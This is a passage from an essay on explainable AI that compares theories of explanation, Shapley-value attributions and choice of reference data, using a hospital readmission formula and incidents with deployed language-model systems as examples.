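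Researchers study training in two main ways. They can examine copies of a model saved at different stages, which *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) compares to embryology, whereas studying a finished model is more like anatomy. They can also change the training and observe the effect. Biderman and colleagues describe an experiment by Qin and others, who trained language models on texts of varying grammatical complexity. The mix of texts determined whether the models learned hierarchical rules of grammar or relied on superficial shortcuts. Because the experimenters chose the mix, this is good evidence that the data caused the difference.

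An account that covers many models may still fail to explain the one in use. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers who study a behaviour across different random seeds treat each seed's peculiarities as noise. Suppose a hospital trained ten models on different random samples of its past cases, and an emergency added about 4 points in nine of them but 10 in the one it deployed. A theory of how the models usually behave would explain the 4 points but not the 10 that the doctor needs explained. Methods of training-data attribution, which estimate how a prediction would change if training examples were removed or reweighted, come closer to what the doctor needs. But studying the training would not reveal that the software had ticked this patient's emergency box by default.

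### Whether a list of weights explains a prediction

Erasmus and colleagues argue that familiar theories of explanation already cover both a network's individual outputs and its accuracy. Their example is a system that sorts mammograms into four grades of breast density. To explain why the system gave an image a certain grade, one lists the network's weights and connections, the numbers that represent the image, and the rule that selects the most probable grade, then deduces the grade from them. To explain why the system is accurate, one cites the training procedure and the 41,479 training mammograms, which together make accurate outputs probable.

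Nobody could follow the deduction through the system's 18 layers, but Erasmus and colleagues argue that this affects only how well we understand the explanation. If a fact follows from one law, it also follows from a hundred more detailed laws that together imply the first, and the longer deduction explains the fact just as well as the shorter one.

Páez objects that nobody can verify such an explanation. Training data rarely determine a single setting of the weights, and many different settings can produce equivalent models, so Páez concludes that we cannot tell which of them generated the output.

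This objection rests on a confusion between what the training data determine and what people can look up. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers know a network's weights exactly and can compute its output for any input. Many formulas might have fitted the hospital's past cases about as well as 5 + 2a + 10e, but the hospital can check which one it installed. A patient without access to the model can't check, and even the hospital needs a record of which version ran and how. Such a record is part of what the philosopher Kathleen Creel calls *run transparency*. Better records or disclosure could solve these problems.

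Páez's objection that a list of weights is not a law is stronger. Hempel required laws to be general, and the weights are particular facts about one model. The readmission formula applies to any patient, so one could call it general, and Páez similarly compares a model's whole function to a law of nature. But the formula describes the scores only while the hospital uses this model.

But an explanation may not need a law, and deduction from laws is not enough to make one. For example, we can deduce that the emergency box was ticked from the readmission formula, the score of 19 and the two earlier admissions, but the score does not explain the tick. Changing the tick would change the score, while overwriting the score on the screen would not change the tick.

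The philosopher James Woodward bases a theory of explanation on this kind of difference. In Watson's summary, an explanation must satisfy three conditions:

1. Its generalisations and observations are at least approximately accurate.
2. It implies the actual outcome when the causes have their actual values.
3. It correctly describes how the outcome would differ if some cause had another value.

The readmission formula satisfies all three. It is the formula the hospital uses, it gives 19 for a = 2 and e = 1, and it gives 9 if e is changed to 0. Páez suggests that a theory of this type would suit machine learning better than the ones Erasmus and colleagues chose. He is right that the weights are not a law in Hempel's sense, but a single prediction can still have a true explanation.

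On accuracy, Páez complains that Erasmus and colleagues have changed what is being explained. Hempel's statistical theory was meant for individual events, and Erasmus and colleagues do not say how details of training could serve as statistical laws. Páez adds that knowing that a model is good at recognising cats does not explain how it recognised a particular cat. That is true, but people may also want an explanation of the model's accuracy.

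The mammogram system's grades matched those of experts in 77% of cases in testing and 90% in the clinic. The system's training was the same in both settings, so training alone cannot explain the increase. The mammograms in the clinic may have been easier to grade, or the experts may have judged them differently, especially if they saw the system's grade first. An explanation of accuracy must therefore include the cases and the human judgements used to measure it.

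The two sides differ less over what the doctor should receive, since neither would expect a printout of the weights to help. Erasmus and colleagues would still call the list of weights an explanation, but would then "interpret" it, meaning turn it into an explanation that is easier to understand. Páez would stop calling such lists explanations and speak of "understandable AI".

### Training as part of the answer

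Räz holds that the full history of an output is too large to grasp, so it does not count as an explanation. Explaining the output requires leaving facts out, averaging over them or simplifying, but each simplification makes the account less accurate.

What to leave out depends on the type of explanation, which Räz writes as:

explanans type → explanandum type

On the left are the parts of machine learning that do the explaining, and on the right is the part to be explained. D is the training dataset, O the optimisation procedure, M the model, F the function it computes, and ŷ an output. Räz gives these examples, among others:

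- **M → ŷ** explains an output using the trained model, without mentioning how it was trained. Heatmaps are of this type.
- **{M, O} → F** explains the model's function using both the model and the way it learned.
- **{D′, F} → F** tries out new data, D′, on a model whose inner workings are hidden, to learn about its general behaviour.

Suppose the patient asks about their score, and the technician replies that the recorded emergency added 10 points. This explanation is of type M → ŷ. If the patient says that 10 points seems a lot, the technician could add that emergency patients in the training data came back more often, so the fitting procedure gave emergencies a large weight. The explanation is now of type {D, O, M} → ŷ, because it includes training but still explains the patient's score. If the doctor asks why an emergency adds 10 points for everyone, the explanation is of type {D, O}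 → F, because it explains why training produced this function.

This distinction answers part of Robbins's argument. The remark about training pictures of gorillas was unsatisfying because it was vague enough to apply to any label on any picture. If Google had found that its training data contained very few dark-skinned faces, that fact about training would have helped to explain this label, and a list of the relevant pixels would not have included it.

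### Explaining the model or explaining the world

People who ask about a prediction may be less interested in the model than in what it predicts. Watson imagines an accurate model that diagnoses a patient, Jack, with a rare disease although he has no symptoms. The treatment is dangerous, so Jack and his doctor ask why the model made this diagnosis. They might be asking what in the model led to the diagnosis, or what in Jack's body accounts for the disease.

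The question about the model is often easy to investigate. One can lower the heart rate in a copy of Jack's record and see whether the diagnosis changes. If it does, heart rate made a difference to the prediction, but it may play no part in causing the disease and could instead be a sign of some unmeasured process that does. A body with a lower heart rate and all of Jack's other measurements might not be biologically possible.

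Watson uses the same distinction to settle a dispute about how to measure the importance of an input. *Marginal* measures change an input while ignoring its connections with the other inputs. *Conditional* measures ask whether an input provides any information about the outcome that the other inputs do not. They test different hypotheses about when an input Xⱼ is unimportant:

- Marginal: Xⱼ ⊥ {Y, X₋ⱼ}
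- Conditional: Xⱼ ⊥ Y | X₋ⱼ

Here ⊥ means "is independent of", Y is the outcome, X₋ⱼ stands for all the other inputs, and the vertical bar means "given".

Suppose the hospital's data also included each patient's arrival department, which always matched the emergency tick but was not used in the formula. The tick would count as important under a marginal measure, because changing it moves the score by 10 points, but as unimportant under a conditional measure, because the department already provides the same information. Watson recommends marginal measures for auditing a model, such as for reliance on race, and conditional measures for learning about the disease. Critics of marginal measures point out that they can require predictions for impossible cases, such as pregnant men. This problem matters more to someone studying patients than to someone checking what the model does.

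In *What does explainable AI explain?*, Freiesleben (2023) also separates explanations of the model from explanations of the phenomenon, and notes that either may be causal or only describe associations. The distinction between model and phenomenon affects what advice to give. Freiesleben and co-authors argue that recommendations should help people improve their actual qualifications rather than game the predictor. In the hospital, correcting the false tick would lower the patient's score without making the patient healthier. A nurse's visit after discharge might make a return less likely, but the score would stay the same.

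A model can help explain the world. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, distinguish a narrow form of explainable AI, which explains how a model works, from a broad form, which also seeks real-world reasons for the model's success. In one of their examples, particle physicists statistically removed certain physical information from the data, and a neural network's performance collapsed. This showed that the network had relied on the information, but not how it had stored or used it.

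A model can predict a phenomenon accurately without explaining it. AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence, but does not supply a mechanism for how proteins fold. Boge and Mosig argue that researchers should combine the patterns a model uses with background knowledge to form a hypothesis, and then test it on new evidence. They compare this process to the search for a scurvy cure. Lemons cured sailors, but boiled lemon juice and West Indian limes often failed, which ruled out the hypothesis that any citrus juice would work.

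To judge such tests, Boge and Mosig use a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains evidence E. Leaving out background knowledge, it is

[P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

The score ranges from −1, when the hypothesis H would perfectly explain the absence of the evidence E, to 1, when H perfectly explains E. In a good test, researchers look for evidence that scores close to 1 for one hypothesis and close to −1 for its rival.

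Suppose emergency patients return more often than others. This may be because they leave hospital in worse health, or because they are more likely to live alone. The hospital could compare emergency and planned patients who all live with their families. If the difference in return rates disappeared, living alone would be the better explanation. The readmission formula has no input for living arrangements, so examining it could not settle the question.

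### Matching questions to objects

According to Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, no single kind of explanation deserves priority, because people want explanations for different purposes. Yao distinguishes four kinds:

- **Diagnostic** explanations identify what in a model led to a particular output.
- **Expectation** explanations describe regularities in its behaviour.
- **Explication** explanations make an output understandable to a particular audience.
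- **Role** explanations address whether the model is suitable for the job people give it.

Yao separates them because each points to a different place to intervene. Investigators of an air crash start with the flight recorder, which shows the state of the aircraft before the accident. But they also examine the pilots, maintenance crews and operating procedures, because they want to prevent the next crash. Likewise, a hospital that correctly explains one of a model's outputs may still not know what to change.

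The four categories do not correspond exactly to the objects discussed here. Explication depends on the audience rather than on what is being explained, and training has no category of its own. Yao's idea of looking for the place to intervene still works for training, as the readmission score shows:

| Question | Object | Possible place to intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Why did this patient score 19? | One output | The patient's record |
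| How do recorded emergencies affect scores? | The model's general behaviour | The form of the model, including its inputs |
| Why does an emergency add 10 points? | The training | The past cases or the fitting method |
| Why do scores average 16 here? | The model and the data it now meets | The software that fills in the records |
| Why is this patient likely to return? | The patient's health and circumstances | The patient's care |
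| Should staff rely on this score? | The model's role in the hospital | Hospital policy |

Several kinds of explanation can be acceptable without being interchangeable. In another of Yao's examples, someone receives the wrong prescription. Showing that a qualified doctor wrote it does not explain the mistake, which may have come from poor judgement or a faulty test. But it does answer the question of whether the prescriber was entitled to prescribe at all.

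## Deciding whether the model and its deployment data count as one object

The readmission formula's average score rose from 9 to 16 when it moved to the new hospital, although nobody changed the formula. If staff ask why, they may be asking about more than the model. According to what one could call the *joint-object thesis*, the thing to explain about a deployed prediction is a fact about the trained model and its deployment data together.

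The thesis has two readings. Let f be the trained model, x one input, and Q the population of inputs that the model receives in a given place and period.

- **Single input:** the fact to explain is that f returned ŷ for x on a particular run.
- **Population:** the fact to explain is that f has some property on Q, such as an average score of 16 or a certain error rate.

Whether the model and its deployment data count as one object or two, the fact to be explained is a relation between them, like Anna's being taller than Ben. Someone who asks why Anna is taller is asking about both people, even if the answer is only that Anna grew quickly last year. Neither reading covers every question about a model. For example, people may want to know why a recorded emergency adds 10 points, which it would do even if the hospital had no patients.

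### Creel's three kinds of transparency

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three things that people can know about a computer system:

- **Functional transparency** is knowledge of the algorithm it follows, such as 5 + 2a + 10e.
- **Structural transparency** is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- **Run transparency** is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data.

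Each can exist without the others. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey knew which model they wanted to compute, but found coding errors only when they computed it with two standard software packages and compared the results. Correct code can also give bad results. Cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt their data, and nobody could discover this by reading the program.

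Creel's other example of a problem with a run is more like the hospital's. Some scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend use the number of earlier arrests. If police are more likely to arrest people of one race for the same crimes, the scores will be biased. Someone who knows only the algorithm and the code can't detect this bias, because that also requires knowing how the data were collected, how they are distributed and how the software uses them.

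Run transparency supports the thesis because a full description of a model does not settle every fact about its predictions. A technician with the readmission formula and a perfect copy of its code could not tell what score the patient received without seeing the patient's record. But Creel is writing about what people need to know, and we often need to know about one thing to explain another. Creel also counts knowledge of training data as run transparency. When Google researchers had an image-recognition network generate pictures of dumbbells, the pictures included arms, which suggested that the training photographs had rarely shown a dumbbell without an arm.

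### Arguments for including the data

A model needs an input to make a prediction, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes an explanation as showing why or how a system produced a specific output from a specific input. This favours the single-input reading, though not decisively, because a necessary condition isn't always part of the explanation someone wants. A match can't burn without oxygen, but someone who asks why it caught fire is rarely asking about oxygen. The input matters more than oxygen does in this example, because it changes from patient to patient while the model stays the same.

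Error rates support the population reading, because a model has no error rate until somebody specifies which cases to count. Suppose staff treat every score above some threshold as a prediction that the patient will return, and the resulting predictions are right for 90% of planned patients and 60% of emergency patients. If one stay in five is an emergency, overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84%. If seven in ten are emergencies, it is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 69%, although the model and its accuracy for each kind of patient are unchanged. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* calls this a difference in *case mix* and notes that it can change performance even where every predictor has the same effect on risk.

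*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that looked useful or nearly useless depending on which patients researchers compared. The researchers trained it to detect hip fractures in X-rays and measured its c-statistic, the probability that it ranks a random patient with a fracture above a random patient without one. Guessing would score 0.5. The network scored 0.78 on the test set, 0.67 when the researchers compared fracture patients only with others of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, and 0.52 when they also matched details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order.

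*Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* found that the performance of models that predict when an event will occur also depends on how people measure the inputs. Van Calster and colleagues add that better measurements can make predictions worse. This can happen when a model is trained on carelessly ticked checkboxes, because its weights suit data recorded that way.

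Even some descriptions of a model's general behaviour depend on a population. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, define global explanation methods as describing how a model behaves on average for a given dataset. Many methods measure an input's importance by shuffling its values among the cases. In the training data, shuffling the emergency ticks changes a patient's entry with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The tick has a weight of 10, so scores move by 3.2 points on average, up or down. At the new hospital the probability is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, and scores move by 4.2 points on average. By this measure the tick is more important at the new hospital, although its weight is the same.

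Finally, a model can behave as expected in one place and not in another. Staff at the hospital that supplied the training data see an average of 9 and find nothing puzzling. Staff at the new hospital do, so the puzzling fact cannot be about the formula alone. One objection is that if the formula is the same in both hospitals, the data must have made the difference, and facts that make a difference normally belong in the explanans.

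### Whether the data belong in the explanans

This objection fits Freiesleben and König's lists, which put the prediction, the real-world target and elements inside the model among the things researchers try to explain, and the inputs and the dataset among the things that do the explaining. Putting the data in the explanandum therefore seems to confuse a cause with its effect. It could also make the explanation empty. If the question is why the formula gave 19 for a record with two earlier admissions and a ticked box, "because the box was ticked" only repeats part of the question.

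The reply is that a fact can be about something without describing all of it. "The window shattered" is about the window, and the thinness of the glass may help explain it. "The formula gave 19 for this patient's record" identifies a record without giving its contents, so the tick can still be informative. The tick is a good answer to "why 19 for this patient's record?", but "why 19 for a = 2 and e = 1?" already states the values, so only the formula is left to cite.

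This preserves the thesis as a claim about what the puzzling fact concerns, but it doesn't support the stronger idea that a model and its data merge into one object with one set of causes. The developers fitted the weights and the hospital's software filled in the record, and an explanation has to treat these as separate causes.

### Models as abstract objects

The objection depends on inputs causing outputs. Buijsman argues in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* that, strictly speaking, there are no causes inside a model. A trained model is a mathematical function, and software in general is an abstract specification that many different machines can carry out. For example, 5 + 4 + 10 equals 19 whether or not a computer adds it up.

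Buijsman thinks we can still explain outputs through *counterfactual dependence*: if the input had been different, the output would have been different, and if the training data had been different, the function would have been too. Most of Woodward's theory still applies if we remove the word "cause".

Equations have no direction, so they cannot show why the tick explains the score and not the reverse. Buijsman finds the direction in the order of execution, because any computer running the model has to read the input before it can produce the output. So even on this view, explaining a particular output relies on facts about how computers run the model.

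Buijsman also notes that the abstract model and a computer running it agree only if the code has no bugs and the hardware does not malfunction. This limits how well the view fits the doctor's question. Suppose the box was clear, but a faulty memory chip turned the 0 into a 1 before the calculation. The abstract formula gives 9 for the patient's record, while the screen shows 19. The doctor is asking about the number on the screen, which came from a physical run with ordinary causes. The abstract function is still a good object of explanation for questions about the model's general behaviour.

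A purely mathematical explanation can also depend on a population. Buijsman cites a theorem about tests that estimate people's risk of carrying a disease. If women are more likely than men to be carriers, then, except in very special cases, at least one of three things is true: the estimates are systematically too high or too low for one sex, healthy people of one sex get higher average estimates than healthy people of the other, or carriers of one sex get higher average estimates than carriers of the other. The theorem explains why no model can avoid all three, but it applies only because the two groups have different rates of the disease.

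### The boundary problem

Counting the data as part of the object raises the question of whether to include the recording software, the staff who use it and the hospital that bought it too. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) notes that the explanation of a prediction may lie in the data, the features, the model or the "data pipes" that connect them. Martens and colleagues point out that an AI system usually includes decision logic and business rules in addition to its models.

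In *Beyond Model Interpretability*, Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) argue that some outputs call for a *socio-structural* explanation, which cites the institutions, norms and inequalities around a model. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, in which a teacher decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs, and Mary gets the A. The fact that she wrote an original and thoughtful exam does not fully explain her grade, because under this rule an excellent exam earns an A only if it is the best in the class.

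The main case is an algorithm that US hospitals used to allocate extra care. It predicted costs, which its designers used as a stand-in for medical need. Care for Black patients cost on average $1,800 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A list of important inputs would have included past costs, but would not have shown that Black patients' costs were low partly because they had less access to care.

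This shows that an explanation may need to cite social structures, but it doesn't show that those structures are part of what is being explained. A drought can help to explain a famine without being part of the famine. Smart and Kasirzadeh say that the prediction is typically the explanandum and that social structures partly explain it. Their case still supports the population reading, since nobody could have discovered the disparity from one patient's score.

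A workable boundary includes the model and the data it received, but not the causes of those data. The tick falls inside because the formula used it. The software's default setting, the staff who left it on and the hospital's purchasing rules are possible causes of the tick, so they fall outside. This boundary is too narrow for some questions. If the hospital sends a nurse to everyone who scores above 15, "why did this patient get a visit?" is about the model together with that rule. Someone who asks this wants an explanation of the visit, which is a different fact from the score, rather than of the score's earlier causes.

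### Retraining and performative prediction

The object may also change before anyone can explain it, because developers retrain models and a model's predictions can alter the data it later receives. In *performative prediction*, a prediction influences the outcome it is meant to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this as a distribution shift in response to a model's deployment.

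This worry predates machine learning. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought any authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it forecast and so become wrong. Other scholars later argued that a forecast can in principle equal the outcome it brings about, as long as outcomes respond continuously to forecasts.

Suppose 40% of a ward's patients would return if nobody made a forecast. When staff see a forecast p, they arrange home visits that reduce the actual rate to 0.4 − 0.5p. A forecast of 40% therefore reduces the rate to 20%. After retraining on that result, the model forecasts 20%, staff arrange fewer visits, and 30% of patients return. Further rounds give 25%, then 27.5%, and eventually settle at about 26.7%, where the forecast matches the actual rate.

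*Performative Prediction* (2020) studies this process in general. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Each round of retraining chooses

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the smallest average loss on D(θₜ)

A model is *performatively stable* if it has the smallest loss on the data it produces when deployed, so it doesn't need retraining. Retraining reaches such a model only under certain conditions. On the ward, the forecasts would swing further from the stable value with each retraining if each extra percentage point in the forecast reduced the actual rate by more than one point.

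A model can be stable without being informative. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives simple examples in which predictions match the outcomes they help produce but explain none of the variation in those outcomes.

One can reply to the objection about change by putting a date on the question. One can ask about version 3 of the model and the patients it scored in March, if the hospital kept the records. But a date does not remove every difficulty. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if a model leads to effective care, some of the events it predicted will not happen, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

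Performative prediction is one of the better arguments for the population reading. If the data depend on which model is in use, a full account of the data has to mention the model. Performative prediction matters much less for the single-input reading. The patient's score of 19 was produced before anyone could act on it, so a later home visit cannot have helped cause it. At most, earlier scores may have led to care that affected the patient's number of earlier admissions.

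### The emergency box on each reading

On the single-input reading, the fact to explain is that the formula returned 19 for this patient's record. The two earlier admissions, the tick and the formula explain it.

On the population reading, the fact to be explained is that scores at the new hospital average 16. Suppose that one stay in five there is really an emergency, as in the training data, and that every real emergency has a tick. Seven records in ten have a tick, so half of all records have a false one. Each tick adds 10 points to a score, so false ticks add 10 × 0.5 = 5 points to the average.

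That product is the clearest reason to treat the fact as a relation. The 10 comes from the model and the 0.5 from the data, and if either were zero, the false ticks would add nothing. A formula that ignored the box, such as 7 + 2a, would also average 9 on the training data but only 11 at the new hospital. The ticks explain the difference from the training data, and the weight explains the difference from the other formula. The 5 points can't be divided into a part due to the model and a part due to the data.

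The two readings also lead to different discoveries. On the same assumptions, five in every seven ticks are false, so a given patient's tick has about a 71% chance of being false. That is a good reason to check the patient's record, but the check may still show that the tick is correct. Conversely, a technician who explained every score separately would correctly write "a recorded emergency added 10 points" for seven patients in ten, and might never notice that far too many patients had a recorded emergency.

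### Language-model systems

The readmission formula takes two numbers as input. A large language model, the kind behind a chatbot, takes a long text that may contain the developer's standing instructions (the *system prompt*), the user's message, documents retrieved from the web and the results of using tools. All of these can change while the model's weights stay fixed.

Two incidents with the chatbot Grok show how deployment data can affect a model's output. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the developer, xAI, as saying that someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt in May 2025, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The problem two months later came from retrieved web pages. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's account that Grok, when asked for its surname, searched the web because it had none,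 and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI responded by editing the system prompt. An explanation of the weights alone would have missed the altered instruction in the first case and the meme in the second.

Prompts and retrieved documents fit within the boundary suggested above because the model receives them as input, but other settings do not. In April 2026 Anthropic reported on complaints that its programming assistant, Claude Code, had become worse. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, and added an instruction to be less wordy that harmed the quality of the code. Willison (2026) concluded that the faults lay in the "harness", the software around the models, and not in the models themselves. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises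 stricter quality controls* reports that, according to the company, the API, which other software uses to call the models directly, was unaffected.

Anthropic's tests had missed all three problems. InfoQ (2026) reports that staff were using different builds from the public, that the deletion bug appeared only in sessions left idle, and that the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% fall in quality from changes to the prompt. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline, and the engineers had to divide the user population to explain it.

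Sometimes even the weights and the full text of the input are not enough to explain an output. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run its models. One sent requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A third, in the software that translates code for the chips, could discard the most probable next word. This depended on factors such as which operations had run just before and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Only a record of the run could reveal these faults, as with Creel's cosmic rays.

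Runs can also differ without any fault, because a language model usually picks each word at random according to the probabilities it has calculated. Someone who asks why the model gave a particular answer may have to accept an explanation of why that answer was likely.

The hardest cases are agents, systems in which language models plan and carry out tasks over many steps. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that methods designed for single predictions fail for agents. SHAP, for example, divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs by considering every combination of them. When SHAP is applied to the parts of an agent, most combinations make no sense, because a planning component has nothing to plan with if the component that reads the situation is missing. Errors can also surface several steps after they occur. In one of their hypothetical cases,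 a misreading affects the choice of tool four steps later and causes a failure three steps after that.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that explanations must cover the whole system over the whole task. They base this on an analysis of how agents are built rather than on an experiment, so a careful chain of single-step explanations might work as well. Such a chain would have to record where each input came from. If an agent writes a mistaken note to a file at step two and reads it at step four, the note is both part of the model's input data and the model's own output. An investigator who saved only the input to step four would find the mistake there and might blame whoever supplied the file.

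## Choosing the data that define the expected prediction

A hospital cannot ask every doctor what score they expected, so most explanation software has a built-in foil. *Feature-attribution* methods divide a prediction among the model's inputs. Many of them divide up the difference between that prediction and an ordinary or average one. The cases that define the ordinary prediction are the *reference data*. Programmers also call them background data, or a *baseline* if there is only one case. The same prediction by the same model can get a different explanation if the reference data change.

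### Shapley values

The best-known way to divide the difference comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to share a team's winnings among players who may be worth more together than apart. In machine learning, the inputs are the players and the prediction is the winnings.

For a model with M inputs, let S be any set of them. Let v(S) be the average prediction when the inputs in S have the patient's values and the other inputs have values from the reference data. The Shapley value of input i is

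φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the change in the average prediction when input i switches from reference values to the patient's value. This change may depend on which inputs have already switched, so the formula averages it over every possible order. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

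Suppose a model adds 10 points only for emergency patients who have been in hospital before, and we compare a patient who meets both conditions with one who meets neither. If we switch the two inputs one at a time, the second one gets all 10 points. The Shapley value averages over the two possible orders, so each input gets 5 points.

Shapley values always add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. In any order, we start from the average over the reference data, switch one input at a time, and finish at the patient's own prediction. The steps therefore add up to the whole difference, and so do their averages:

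φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M = f(x) − (average of f over the reference data)

Shapley proved that this is the only division that meets certain fairness conditions, such as giving nothing to a player who never makes a difference. But Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show that several methods based on his proof give different answers for the same prediction. The answers differ because the proof takes v as given and the methods define it differently.

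### The readmission score against two averages

For a model that only adds up weighted inputs, each Shapley value is the input's weight times the distance between its value and its average, a formula that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use to check attribution software. The patient has two earlier admissions and a ticked emergency box, so the contributions to the score of 19 are:

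| Reference data | Average score | Earlier admissions | Recorded emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 9 | 2 × (2 − 1) = 2 | 10 × (1 − 0.2) = 8 | 10 |
| New hospital | 16 | 2 × (2 − 2) = 0 | 10 × (1 − 0.7) = 3 | 3 |
| Gap between the two | 7 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The training data suit someone who asks why this patient scores so much higher than the patients the model learned from, and the recorded emergency explains most of that difference. The new hospital's data suit a nurse who asks why this patient scores higher than others on the ward. The patient's two earlier admissions explain none of the difference in that case, because two is the average at the new hospital.

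The last row, the rise in the average score, connects the other two because the patient is 3 points above the local average, which is 7 points above the training average.

A technician who saw only the comparison with the new hospital could easily overlook the faulty software, because false ticks are so common there that they have raised the average and a ticked box looks nearly normal. Reference data from the place where a model is used will make any common mistake look ordinary.

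The doctor's foil is the patient's own record without the tick, not either average. That record's score is 9, which happens to equal the training average, but the two baselines divide the difference between 19 and 9 differently. Compared with the patient's record without the tick, the emergency contributes 10 and the earlier admissions contribute 0. Compared with the training average, they contribute 8 and 2.

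### Fitting the reference data to the question

Merrick and Taly propose that the person asking a contrastive question should choose reference data that match it. For example, if grading software gives an essay a B+, the student may want it compared with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with every essay.

Their proposal relies on a theorem that the Shapley values for a set of reference cases are the average of the Shapley values for each reference case on its own. An explanation relative to a thousand loan applicants is thus an average of a thousand one-to-one comparisons, many of which may be irrelevant to the question.

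Merrick and Taly tested this on a model trained on data from Lending Club, a loan company. The model gave a high-income applicant a risk score of 0.28, which was too high for a loan. The average score was 0.14 among all applicants and 0.05 among those the model would accept.

| Input | Compared with all applicants | Compared with accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
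| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt relative to income | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Recently opened accounts come first in both columns. Debt, credit score and income together account for almost a third of the gap between this applicant and the accepted ones, but an applicant who saw only the first column might conclude that they had played no part in the rejection.

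Poorly chosen reference data can make an explanation useless. Another of Merrick and Taly's models predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. When the reference cases had values picked evenly from the whole possible range, the explanation attributed one person's low prediction almost entirely to their having no capital gains, even though over 90% of people in the data had none. Evenly picked values are almost never exactly zero, so the method compared this person with reference cases that almost all had capital gains.

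An average can also hide disagreement among the comparisons. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day contributed only about 3 rentals on average to a prediction of 210, yet it made the largest contribution in over 60% of the individual comparisons. Its contributions were positive in some comparisons and negative in others, so they largely cancelled out.

*Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) describes a method that explains an unusual reading by automatically choosing similar readings to compare it with. This avoids far-fetched comparisons, but the explanation leaves out any feature that all the readings share. If the hospital compared the patient only with others whose box was also ticked, the explanation would attribute none of the score to the tick.

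An organisation could choose reference data that hide the influence of an embarrassing input. *RelShap* (2026) cites work by Laberge and others showing that manipulated reference data can substantially distort the results of SHAP, the most widely used software for estimating Shapley values. Readers can notice this only if the explanation describes the reference data. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution, and treat the reference as the answer to the question "Compared to what?" *OperatorSHAP* (2026) likewise recommends reporting the baseline, because different baselines answer different questions and may give unrelated results.

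### True to the model or true to the data

When some inputs have the patient's values, the software must fill in the others. It can take them from any reference case, which gives a *marginal* average, or only from reference cases that share the patient's known values, which gives a *conditional* average:

- Marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]
- Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

E denotes the average over the reference data, x_S denotes the patient's values for the inputs in S, and X denotes a reference case. The two differ when inputs are related to each other.

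Janzing and colleagues illustrate this with the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which has two inputs and ignores the second. In half the cases both inputs are 0, and in the other half both are 1. The average prediction is ½, and the model predicts 1 when both inputs are 1, so the difference to explain in that case is ½.

With marginal averages, x₁ gets ½ and x₂ gets 0, since changing x₂ never changes the output. With conditional averages, learning that x₂ = 1 reveals that x₁ = 1, so the expected prediction rises from ½ to 1. Feature x₂ gets ½ if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is ¼, the same as x₁'s, although the model doesn't use x₂.

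The same would happen if the data included an entry for the arrival department that the model didn't use but that always matched the emergency tick. For a patient who actually arrived as an emergency, marginal averages assign all 8 points in the comparison with the training data to the tick. Conditional averages assign 4 to the tick and 4 to the department, provided neither is related to earlier admissions.

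Janzing and colleagues argue that only marginal averages are right. They regard a model's inputs as causes of its output, so they would find the effect of one input by setting it to a value without letting the others change in response. They also distinguish a person's real characteristics from the values entered into the model. This distinction is useful for the patient with the false tick, whose stay was planned but whose input was 1, because only the input affected the score.

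The inventors of SHAP based it on conditional averages but approximated them with marginal ones, which are easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal averages are the correct choice, not just an approximation. In their experiments on linear models, marginal attributions had smaller errors than conditional ones. However, they measured errors against the weight-times-distance formula, which gives the marginal attributions, so the experiments are weak evidence about which attributions people should want.

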